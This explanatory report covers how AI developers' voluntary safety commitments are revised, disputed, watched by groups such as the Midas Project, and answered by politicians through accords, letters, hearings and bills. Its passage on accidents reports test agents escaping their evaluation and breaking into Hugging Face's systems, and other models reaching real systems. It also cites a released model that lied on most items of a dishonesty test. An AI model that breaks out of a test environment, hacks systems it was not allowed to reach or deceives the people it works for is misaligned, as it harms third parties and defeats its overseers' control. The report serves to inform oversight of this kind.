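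A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing tests applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further tests and found no reason to hold the model back. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

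That inference is plausible but unproven. The gap between the two scores also overstates the change, because a model usually does better on such a test when it has longer to think. Still, Google's two answers were hard to reconcile, and it gave the second only after somebody asked again.

xAI gave its critics an easier case. According to Gallagher, it published its full framework in August 2025, six months late under the Seoul commitments. In it, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

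xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that a coding model can be more dangerous if it lies, because it may act on its own instead of merely answering questions. Of all these cases, this one looks most like a plain breach, and it is easy to see because xAI had committed to a number.

### How watchdogs work

Most of this scrutiny involves patient reading. Watchdogs first need a copy of every policy, because a company can replace a document on its website and leave only the current version. They save their own copies or use public web archives. The Midas Project runs a public tracker, Watchtower, that records policy changes and alleged violations by the major developers.

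Outsiders then compare the versions line by line. Anthropic helps by keeping its old policies online and publishing marked-up comparisons for many of the updates. It provides none for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, so outsiders had to make that comparison themselves.

Some of the differences are tiny. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to update the public text before a change took effect, while version 3.0 allowed it to do so on the same day. Other edits are short but more important. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It explained in the changelog that such insiders were not central to the threats the standard was meant to address. That same month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused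 the company of retreating without saying so.

Comparing a new policy with the old one can also reveal changes that the announcement leaves out. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without an explanation. They also found that Anthropic had removed a threshold for models able to do the work of a junior researcher. Under the old policy, if a model crossed that threshold, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of a misaligned model to acceptable levels.

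Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It did not mention the threshold's removal when it announced version 3.0. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new risk reports may cover similar ground, so it was still doing some of the work that it no longer had a duty to do.

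Watchdogs then check the policy against what the company publishes about each new model. The Midas Project's case against OpenAI relied on the system card. Its introduction announced the safeguards, but Gallagher writes that OpenAI acknowledged only on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This work requires someone who reads that far and understands the material. Former employees like Adler are very useful because they know how a company runs its tests and can tell an unusual omission from a normal one.

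The Midas Project is not neutral. Gallagher argues for independent standards in her article, and she describes the old Anthropic policy as binding without mentioning the footnote. But the group quotes the company documents it criticises, so anyone can check its claims against them. Its weaker claims, such as the one about the model behind Deep Think, depend on facts that only the company knows.

### What the disputes cost the companies

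| Case | Type of dispute | Who noticed, and how soon | Company's answer | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its duty to pause, 2026 | Open revision | Anthropic announced it | One company cannot pause usefully while others continue | Lost trust among some supporters |
| OpenAI may adjust safeguards to rivals, 2025 | Open revision | Reporters, the same day | Four conditions would limit any change | Critical coverage |
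| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Vague clause, or a breach | Midas Project, within five days | The watchdog misread the framework | Critical coverage, with no known official finding |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Late report, with no fixed deadline | Critics within weeks, parliamentarians after five months | It was keeping its commitments | A public rebuke |
| Google updates Deep Think, 2026 | Vague clause, or a late report | Midas Project, within about a week | Existing tests applied, then further tests had shown it was safe | Little |
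| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Apparent breach | Midas Project, from the model's test score | The limit did not cover coding models | Little |

Specialists usually noticed a changed or apparently broken commitment within days, and most of their evidence came from documents the companies had published themselves. But none of these disputes is known to have led to a fine, a withdrawn model or a restored promise. The clearest result was that Anthropic tidied up its wording after readers complained. Google also published its model card after criticism, though it might have done so then anyway.

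Anthropic also kept its standing with outside assessors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the industry's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but they still graded Anthropic highest.

Some consequences would not show up in a table. A researcher may have turned down a job, or a legislator may have decided that promises were not enough. Companies may have kept other promises because they expected scrutiny. Karnofsky describes the fear of embarrassment as one of the original purposes of these policies, and he credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to misuse for biological weapons than they would otherwise have been.

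The table also leaves out every case that nobody noticed. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the weak tests, so a developer that made the same mistakes and said nothing would now appear to have a cleaner record than Anthropic.

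## How have elected politicians responded to voluntary commitments?

Watchdogs can embarrass a company that weakens or breaks a promise, but they can't penalize it. Elected politicians can make the promise legally binding. Short of that, they can call executives to testify and demand records that outsiders wouldn't otherwise see. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, were content to rely on a new set of voluntary promises, while several Democrats thought these were no substitute for a law.

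### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. (The same day, Trump ordered federal officials to call AI "super intelligence".) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

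The companies promised four layers of controls, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. First, each company will use internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team will confirm that the controls are working and have any problems fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company addresses their findings.

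Suppose a model in training starts probing a server it has no reason to access. The controls should raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team should find the fault, and if the team misses it, the auditor should catch it. The board committee would then hear about the problem and press the managers to fix it. The auditor's reports go to the committee, so the public would hear about the problem only if the company decided to tell them.

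The accord adds a kind of checking that the eight White House commitments of 2023 lacked, since none of them provided for an auditor or a board committee. But it is vague about how the checking works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company can presumably choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House also announced no way to enforce the commitments.

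The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of these gaps. But the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Plaintiffs had already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

The 2023 preamble called voluntary commitments a first step toward binding obligations, but the 2026 accord says only that it might be sensible to write the four steps into law later. The accord also relies on a different checker from the one Trump chose in June, when, according to Crowell & Moring, he ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release.

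### The case for leaving it to the companies

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was already seeing "tremendous self-policing". He gave reporters two reasons for relying on it: frontier models were so complex that it was very hard for anyone to inspect them, and the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who used the models for harm. Earlier that day he had said that the United States should not "stifle" AI, which his administration treats as an economic and strategic contest with China.

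Trump's argument from complexity is hard to reconcile with the accord, whose third layer depends on an outsider doing the kind of inspection he thought so hard. Law enforcement is also only a partial answer, because the FBI can pursue someone who uses a model to commit a crime but would normally have no reason to act if a developer skipped a promised test. Duball noticed that Trump's list left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. But five days later, Trump named the commission's chairman as one of four leaders of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days.

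Competition with China is a more serious concern, because American developers could lose their lead if a law slowed only them. But it is a weak objection to a law requiring the same four layers, which the six companies have said they will put in place anyway. Such a law would slow them only through extra paperwork and lawsuits, or if they had not meant to keep their promise. It would also bind developers that never signed.

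Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas for legislation in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was "elusive". A law that prescribed particular tests might well be out of date within a year, but legislators can avoid this by tying duties to what a system can do, as the main House bill on catastrophic risk does. As Speaker, Johnson also has a large say over which bills reach the House floor, so the lack of progress was partly within his control.

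Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, telling reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

### Who rejected the accord

Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), published on the evening of the signing, reported criticism of the accord and calls for stronger action. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, rejected the accord. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, partly welcomed it. Partial support is possible because a politician can approve of outside auditors and still want a law that requires them.

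Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told a technology conference on 8 October that he did not believe "the self-policing moral authority argument" was sufficient, MeriTalk reported. He said there was too much profit to be made and the industry faced a collective action problem. Voluntary restraint would be hard to sustain because a company that took more care than its competitors risked falling behind them. He wanted federal safety protocols and monitors for frontier models during development.

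Anthropic had used much the same reasoning in February, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The company and Senator Schiff agree that competition weakens such promises, which makes it harder to dismiss his objection as a politician's suspicion of big business. Schiff also agreed with Trump about China, saying that oversight should not weaken America's ability to compete.

Outside Congress, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

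The critics could not fairly blame the accord for stopping a federal law, because none was close to passing. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. In Egorov and Harstad's model, a company's restraint hurts campaigners mainly when a regulator is ready to act. No regulator was ready in September, though the elections brought that closer.

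### The deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories. (The White House listed SpaceX, which now owns xAI.) The White House announced the dates afterwards (Reuters, 2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed on 3 December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Who decides what the minimum is |
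| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How it will differ from existing safety staff |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when it reports |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What happens if it does not meet, or finds a breach |

These dates make the accord much easier to check than the promises of 2023. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an external auditor. Some of the other items may be easy to satisfy. Many developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring note, and could simply rename an existing one.

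Oddly, the auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so they may begin work without knowing what to measure the companies against. A company might reasonably hire auditors before settling the details, and an auditor who arrives early could help write better standards. But that auditor would later have to judge work it had shaped, and the company would be paying it for both tasks.

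The board committee has the least firm deadline, and its independence may be hard to protect. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, while the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within a week after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. The dispute was not about the safety of AI models, but the accord relies on directors who can stand up to a chief executive, and Nvidia's directors gave way when two politicians, one of whom had signed the accord, intervened on his behalf.

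In early December, neither deadline had passed. The White House had announced dates for starting work, but none for finishing it, for a first audit, or for publishing results.

### The Paris call

Other governments obtained their own promises in the same period. On 9 November, political leaders and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting convened by French President Emmanuel Macron. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists as signatories six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI, whose researchers had scored the companies'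 frameworks.

The companies promised more openness than they had at the White House. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers will tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut the models down. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and one public collection. If they do, outsiders could compare models without relying on each company's own description.

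Governments also promised to open confidential channels where whistleblowers can report serious risks without fear of retaliation, and to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. The four layers of the September accord contain no comparable duties for the US government.

But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). The presidency also presented the call as the first to unite companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response, although the Seoul commitments had done something very similar two years earlier. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text, but it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because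 it hasn't worked before".

The missing signatories are just as serious a weakness. BetaKit points out that the governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The US Treasury secretary had attended the meeting, as had the leaders of Britain and Japan. Neither Britain nor Japan is on the Canadian list, though Global News counted Japan among the first endorsers. Japan's prime minister said afterwards that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

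Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both documents. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised to hire auditors but not to contribute to the public collection of results, while Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have done the reverse. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, officials kept most of their support for a law when half an industry stayed out of a voluntary programme. These gaps may therefore help those who want legislation, if legislators notice them.

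Politicians who sign a voluntary pledge may still think it is not enough. On 21 September, seven weeks before the Paris meeting, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement calling for mandatory safety testing before companies release advanced models. Twenty-two political leaders supported it, including Canada's Mark Carney, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also asked members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Finland, Norway and Canada then signed the voluntary Paris call. Their leaders may have thought it was the best they could get with American companies taking part, and the call itself mentions the need for a clear regulatory framework.

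Governments can also have a stake in the companies they are supposed to oversee. Shortly before the meeting, Carney's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which signed the Paris call alongside the government. As an investor, a government can demand information that a legislator might struggle to get, but it also stands to lose money if that information reflects badly on the company.

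### Letters, hearings, investigations and bills

Legislators who are dissatisfied with a voluntary commitment can follow up in several ways, and the results depend on whether they ask about a specific commitment or only about the industry in general.

Writing a letter is the easiest way for politicians to respond. The 60 British parliamentarians who wrote to Google in August 2025 cited a specific commitment and a specific model. They obtained a public answer that others could follow up, but they could not compel Google to produce its test results. The 22 leaders who signed the September statement were far more powerful, but they expressed a view about what the rules should be and did not ask any company to account for an existing promise.

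Hearings put executives on the record, and in the United States a witness who lies to Congress commits a crime. An executive who has publicly called the company's auditor independent would have to be more careful when a senator asked how independent the auditor was. Australian parliamentarians held a hearing in October 2026. American committees scheduled Huang to testify in early December, but about Nvidia's chip exports to China rather than its safety promises. His testimony to the Senate Banking Committee was scheduled for the day the accord's signatories met the White House task force.

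The prospect of a hearing can help change a company's conduct. Lau and colleagues report that in the weeks before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia announced new measures to comply with export controls, including a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. The hearing was probably not the only cause, because Congress was also considering stricter export laws and House Democrats had opened their own investigation. Still, none of the disputes over safety frameworks had produced such a clear result.

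An investigation can go further than a hearing because legislators may ask for internal messages and test records as well as testimony. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the July break-in by its agents, so suspicion of the companies is not confined to Democrats. An accident prompted the investigation, but it could still check whether OpenAI kept a promise if it established what the company's framework required before the incident and whether staff had done it. Legislators generally need a subpoena to compel a company that refuses to cooperate, and their ability to issue one usually depends on which party controls the committee.

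A bill does not bind developers until it becomes law, but it has to specify what a voluntary commitment would require as a legal duty. The clearest example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). These requirements resemble those of the accord, but they would be legally binding.

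The FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page draft, which its sponsors split up because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the rest cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, where Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November.

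The sponsors also faced resistance over state laws. For three years, their draft would have overridden state rules on how developers build models, and Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A legislator who wanted stronger checks on developers could therefore have good reason to oppose the package if the federal duties turned out weaker than the state ones or took effect late.

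### After the November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI mattered to the result. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

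The outgoing Congress moved first on the subjects most visible in the campaign. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an infrastructure permitting bill that would also protect households from paying for data centres through their electricity bills. House leaders from both parties backed adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Congress made less progress on frontier safety. A bipartisan group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and assess the causes when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. The caucus could improve what Congress knows about such incidents, but it will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government for information.

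In November, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for developers that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

These changes answer the objection about state laws, but Trahan may lose her Republican partner because of them. The new majority also cannot pass a law alone if Trump continues to oppose one. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, the bill's supporters would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators just to end a filibuster.

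Investigations do not require such a coalition, and incoming committee leaders have promised many. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would have to plant new forests to print all their subpoenas. They plan to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, which bears directly on the companies' commitments, as well as chip exports, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses. It is unclear who will lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

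Any of them could begin with the accord. The companies should have hired their auditors by the time the new chairs settle in, and a committee could ask each company who its auditor is, who chose it, what it is allowed to see and whether Congress may read its first report.

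## Why do some commitments draw more scrutiny than others?

A commitment's importance alone does not explain how much attention it gets. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the debate was mostly among specialists and in the technology press. Seven months later, six companies signed a page of new promises at the White House, and members of Congress were attacking it by that evening, even though the companies were adding commitments rather than dropping one.

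### Fire alarms and quiet politics

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies, which Magazinnik summarises in a set of MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress does the checking itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, which is expensive. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress helps citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, for instance by giving them access to information and the right to sue, and then waits for complaints.

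Legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do the monitoring. They can also spend their time on problems their constituents care about and claim credit for solving them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that rarely patrols may still keep agencies under close control.

The invented model Kestrel broke into 14 of 40 mock networks. Under a police patrol system, an official would read its system card on the day of release, ask for the test results and compare them with the developer's framework, even if nobody had complained. Under a fire alarm system, officials would check only after a watchdog group found a discrepancy or Kestrel broke into a real company.

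The theory fits AI developers imperfectly. Congress can rewrite an agency's instructions or cut its budget, but it can do neither to a company that breaks a voluntary promise. It has also given outsiders few rights to information about these promises, so the companies largely decide what a watchdog can see. Routine patrols seem unlikely to make up for these limits. According to LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, the political scientist Elaine Kamarck found Congress increasingly unwilling to patrol even the executive branch, which it is responsible for overseeing.

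A second theory concerns how much the public cares. Culpepper's main finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), a chapter of a book on the rules for corporate control in Europe and Japan, was that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is the importance that voters attach to an issue.

Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that some issues draw more scrutiny than others because voters can follow only a few, and politicians respond to an issue only when they think voters are watching. On everything else, governments tend to defer to experts, many of whom work for the firms concerned or owe their appointments to those firms. People with less money can still win if they interest the press.

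Whether 14 break-ins out of 40 should count as dangerous is an example of what Culpepper calls quiet politics. Few voters will hear of the question, and many of the people who could answer it work for AI developers. By contrast, local residents understand what it means to build a data centre beside a school, and the company's engineers have no special authority on whether the neighbours should put up with it.

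Culpepper also describes populist politics as "high-volume, low-content". Public interest in AI can likewise grow a lot without people reading safety frameworks.

### Accidents

If accidents drive scrutiny, people should pay more attention to a company's promises after one, especially those the accident calls into question. Events in the summer of 2026 fit this pattern.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Hundreds of them got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached real computer systems during tests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About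 Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

However serious an accident is, it draws no scrutiny until someone outside the company learns of it. In OpenAI's case, the victim raised the alarm before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The tests in which Anthropic's models escaped dated back to April, but the public learned of them only when Anthropic disclosed them.

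The break-in at Hugging Face led people to ask about particular promises. Senator Hawley opened his investigation, and critics asked whether OpenAI's models had crossed the "Critical" threshold in its framework. In September the six companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, a clause that closely matches the summer's accidents.

But accidents draw attention only to the commitments they test. These accidents involved hacking, so they gave nobody a new reason to check the companies' commitments on biological weapons. Waiting for an accident before checking those commitments is a bad plan, because the first visible accident might kill a great many people.

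### Warnings from insiders

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early stages of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. ETV Bharat reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

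Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Two days after Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google had also resigned, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

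Politicians reacted within a day. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on daytime television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House.

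Other insiders had resigned with warnings before Coxon, which allows a rough comparison. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* described the response to Coxon as broader than that to earlier statements by staff at the two companies, and said it included lawmakers who rarely took a forceful part in debates about AI. So an insider's warning isn't enough by itself to draw such a broad response. Coxon's warning came after the break-ins, and current employees supported it.

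The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further, claiming that the letter had brought three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill. That probably gives Coxon too much credit, because Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were already writing an AI bill, and Thune had told Reuters in July that it would deal with catastrophic risks. Coxon's posts may have put pressure on them to finish it.

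It is also unclear how much of this attention went to the companies' commitments. Coxon complained about the race as a whole, so reporters had no particular clause to check. The whistleblower who said that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o into a week reached fewer people but made a claim they could check. Coxon also told NBC, five days after resigning, that lawmakers should let the companies regulate themselves while working out a longer-term system, because he believed the companies' leaders really wanted to slow down.

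Amodei's essay had more to do with commitments. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he proposed that companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify whether a company was following its safety practices and commitments. By 15 September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require outside checks.

This roughly fits Culpepper's theory that companies make concessions once the public is watching. But public attention was not the only cause. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, writes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test models before Coxon resigned, and that a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted the talks. The companies may have been moving towards outside checks anyway.

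### Promises that are hard to read or check

The evidence on the effect of wording comes from individual disputes, because no one appears to have published an experiment on it for frontier safety frameworks. Such an experiment could show people the same promise in plain and in technical language, describe what a company then did, and ask whether it broke the promise.

xAI's numerical limit on how often its models could lie was the easiest promise to check, and the Midas Project noticed when a model exceeded it, but the apparent breach cost xAI little. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how to read one phrase in a long document, yet it drew more coverage. Ease of checking seems to help watchdogs find a breach without making anyone else care about it.

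How easily people can repeat a promise may matter more. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows a comparison because it ended the duty to pause and made several less prominent changes on the same day, in the same political climate. PC Gamer, a computer games magazine, put the pause in its headline, while the removal of the threshold for models that could do a junior researcher's work came up in Williams and Freund's detailed assessment.

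"We will stop if it isn't safe" takes no expertise to understand, whereas the lost threshold takes a paragraph to explain. Williams and Freund also considered the change to the pause commitment more important, so simplicity can't fully explain why it drew more attention. Still, a company that wanted to avoid attention would do better to weaken a technical definition than a simple promise.

### What newsrooms and legislatures look at

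A warning about a broken commitment is useful only if somebody responds to it. If expertise makes a response more likely, newspapers with specialist AI reporters should report more broken commitments than similar papers without them, and legislators with technical staff should ask more specific questions. Researchers have counted which topics the press and legislatures discuss, but nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

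Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied online news published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the White House and Seoul commitments. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that described harms from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The table shows four of these categories for the American articles. An article could fall into more than one category.

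| Type of harm | Share of American articles, % |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 37.3 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 |
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 20.0 |

Safety was not a leading subject, and the 20% figure overstates the press's interest in the dangers that frameworks cover, because it includes ordinary failures such as chatbot safeguards that break easily. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about these failures, and right-leaning ones about loss of control and extinction. In another study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks featured in 6.7% of North American coverage of AI's harms, and societal risks in 50.9%.

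Neither study counted articles about safety promises, which must be an even smaller group. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Some of the most detailed reporting on AI companies appears in paywalled newspapers such as the Wall Street Journal, which broke the news of Coxon's resignation, so the sample is probably closer to what a casual reader sees than to journalists' best work.

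Legislators' attention to AI has also grown from a low base. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for references to AI and related technologies. The share containing them rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

Much of the increase was about jobs. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in 2026. Multiplying these shares by AI's share of all speeches shows that speeches on AI and work grew from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, which is roughly three-fifths of the overall rise. Speeches on all other AI topics, including deepfakes, military drones and safety frameworks, grew only from about 0.87% to 1.13%. The data end in April 2026, before the summer's accidents, so they don't cover how parliaments responded to those.

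A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines them for signs of industry influence. Three hearings covered rules and legislation in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders. The first took place before the White House commitments existed, and none of the other five was devoted to whether the companies were keeping them.

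Culpepper's argument suggests why companies benefit when policymakers lack expertise. A senator who doesn't know what a capability threshold is can still ask whether AI will kill everyone, and an executive can answer thoughtfully without mentioning the threshold. A well-informed aide could help the senator ask why the company removed it.

### Elections and parties

An approaching election gives politicians a reason to take up whatever worries voters, but an election and a warning from an insider may not fully explain the attention in September 2026. Both were present in the summer of 2024, after Jan Leike left OpenAI that May complaining that safety had come second to new products, and the response was narrower than the response to Coxon. However, AI was also weaker in 2024, and data centres were a much smaller campaign issue.

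Politicians also stayed interested after the election, when the Democrats due to lead committees in January 2027 promised investigations. They may be thinking of the next election, but they will also have the power to investigate, which most of them lacked before.

Party position is easier to study. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented AI as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of the speeches that took a clear view of its effects on work. Radical-left parties presented it as a threat in about 90% of theirs. Parties in government were also more likely than opposition parties to talk about opportunity, even after allowing for ideology, country and year. Governments have to answer for economic growth, and they often want to use the technology themselves.

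This matches events in the United States, where Democrats, then in opposition, led the calls for new rules in September, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. Those events do not show whether ideology or opposition mattered more. Comparing what the same politicians said about the promises Biden and Trump each obtained could help answer that. Neither set of promises carried penalties, and only Trump's included auditors, so a Democrat who praised Biden's and condemned Trump's would be responding partly to who was in the White House.

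### The argument from competition

Companies and politicians often argue that strict rules would help rivals, above all in China, but there is little sign that hearing this makes people less interested in whether companies keep their promises. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, most voters still supported federal oversight after reading a warning that it could slow American development. Senator Schiff accepted the concern about China but still asked for federal monitors.

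Competition gives companies a serious reason to abandon their most demanding commitments, but little excuse for neglecting those that barely slow them down. A company that pauses for a year may well lose its lead to rivals, and Anthropic relied on this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. Publishing a system card on time or answering a senator's letter causes hardly any delay.

It can also support more checking. In September, Elon Musk called for leading American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release. Chinese companies might not agree, but if they did, a cautious American developer would have less reason to fear that its rivals were cutting corners.

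### February and September compared

| | Anthropic's revision, February 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | One company | The president and six companies |
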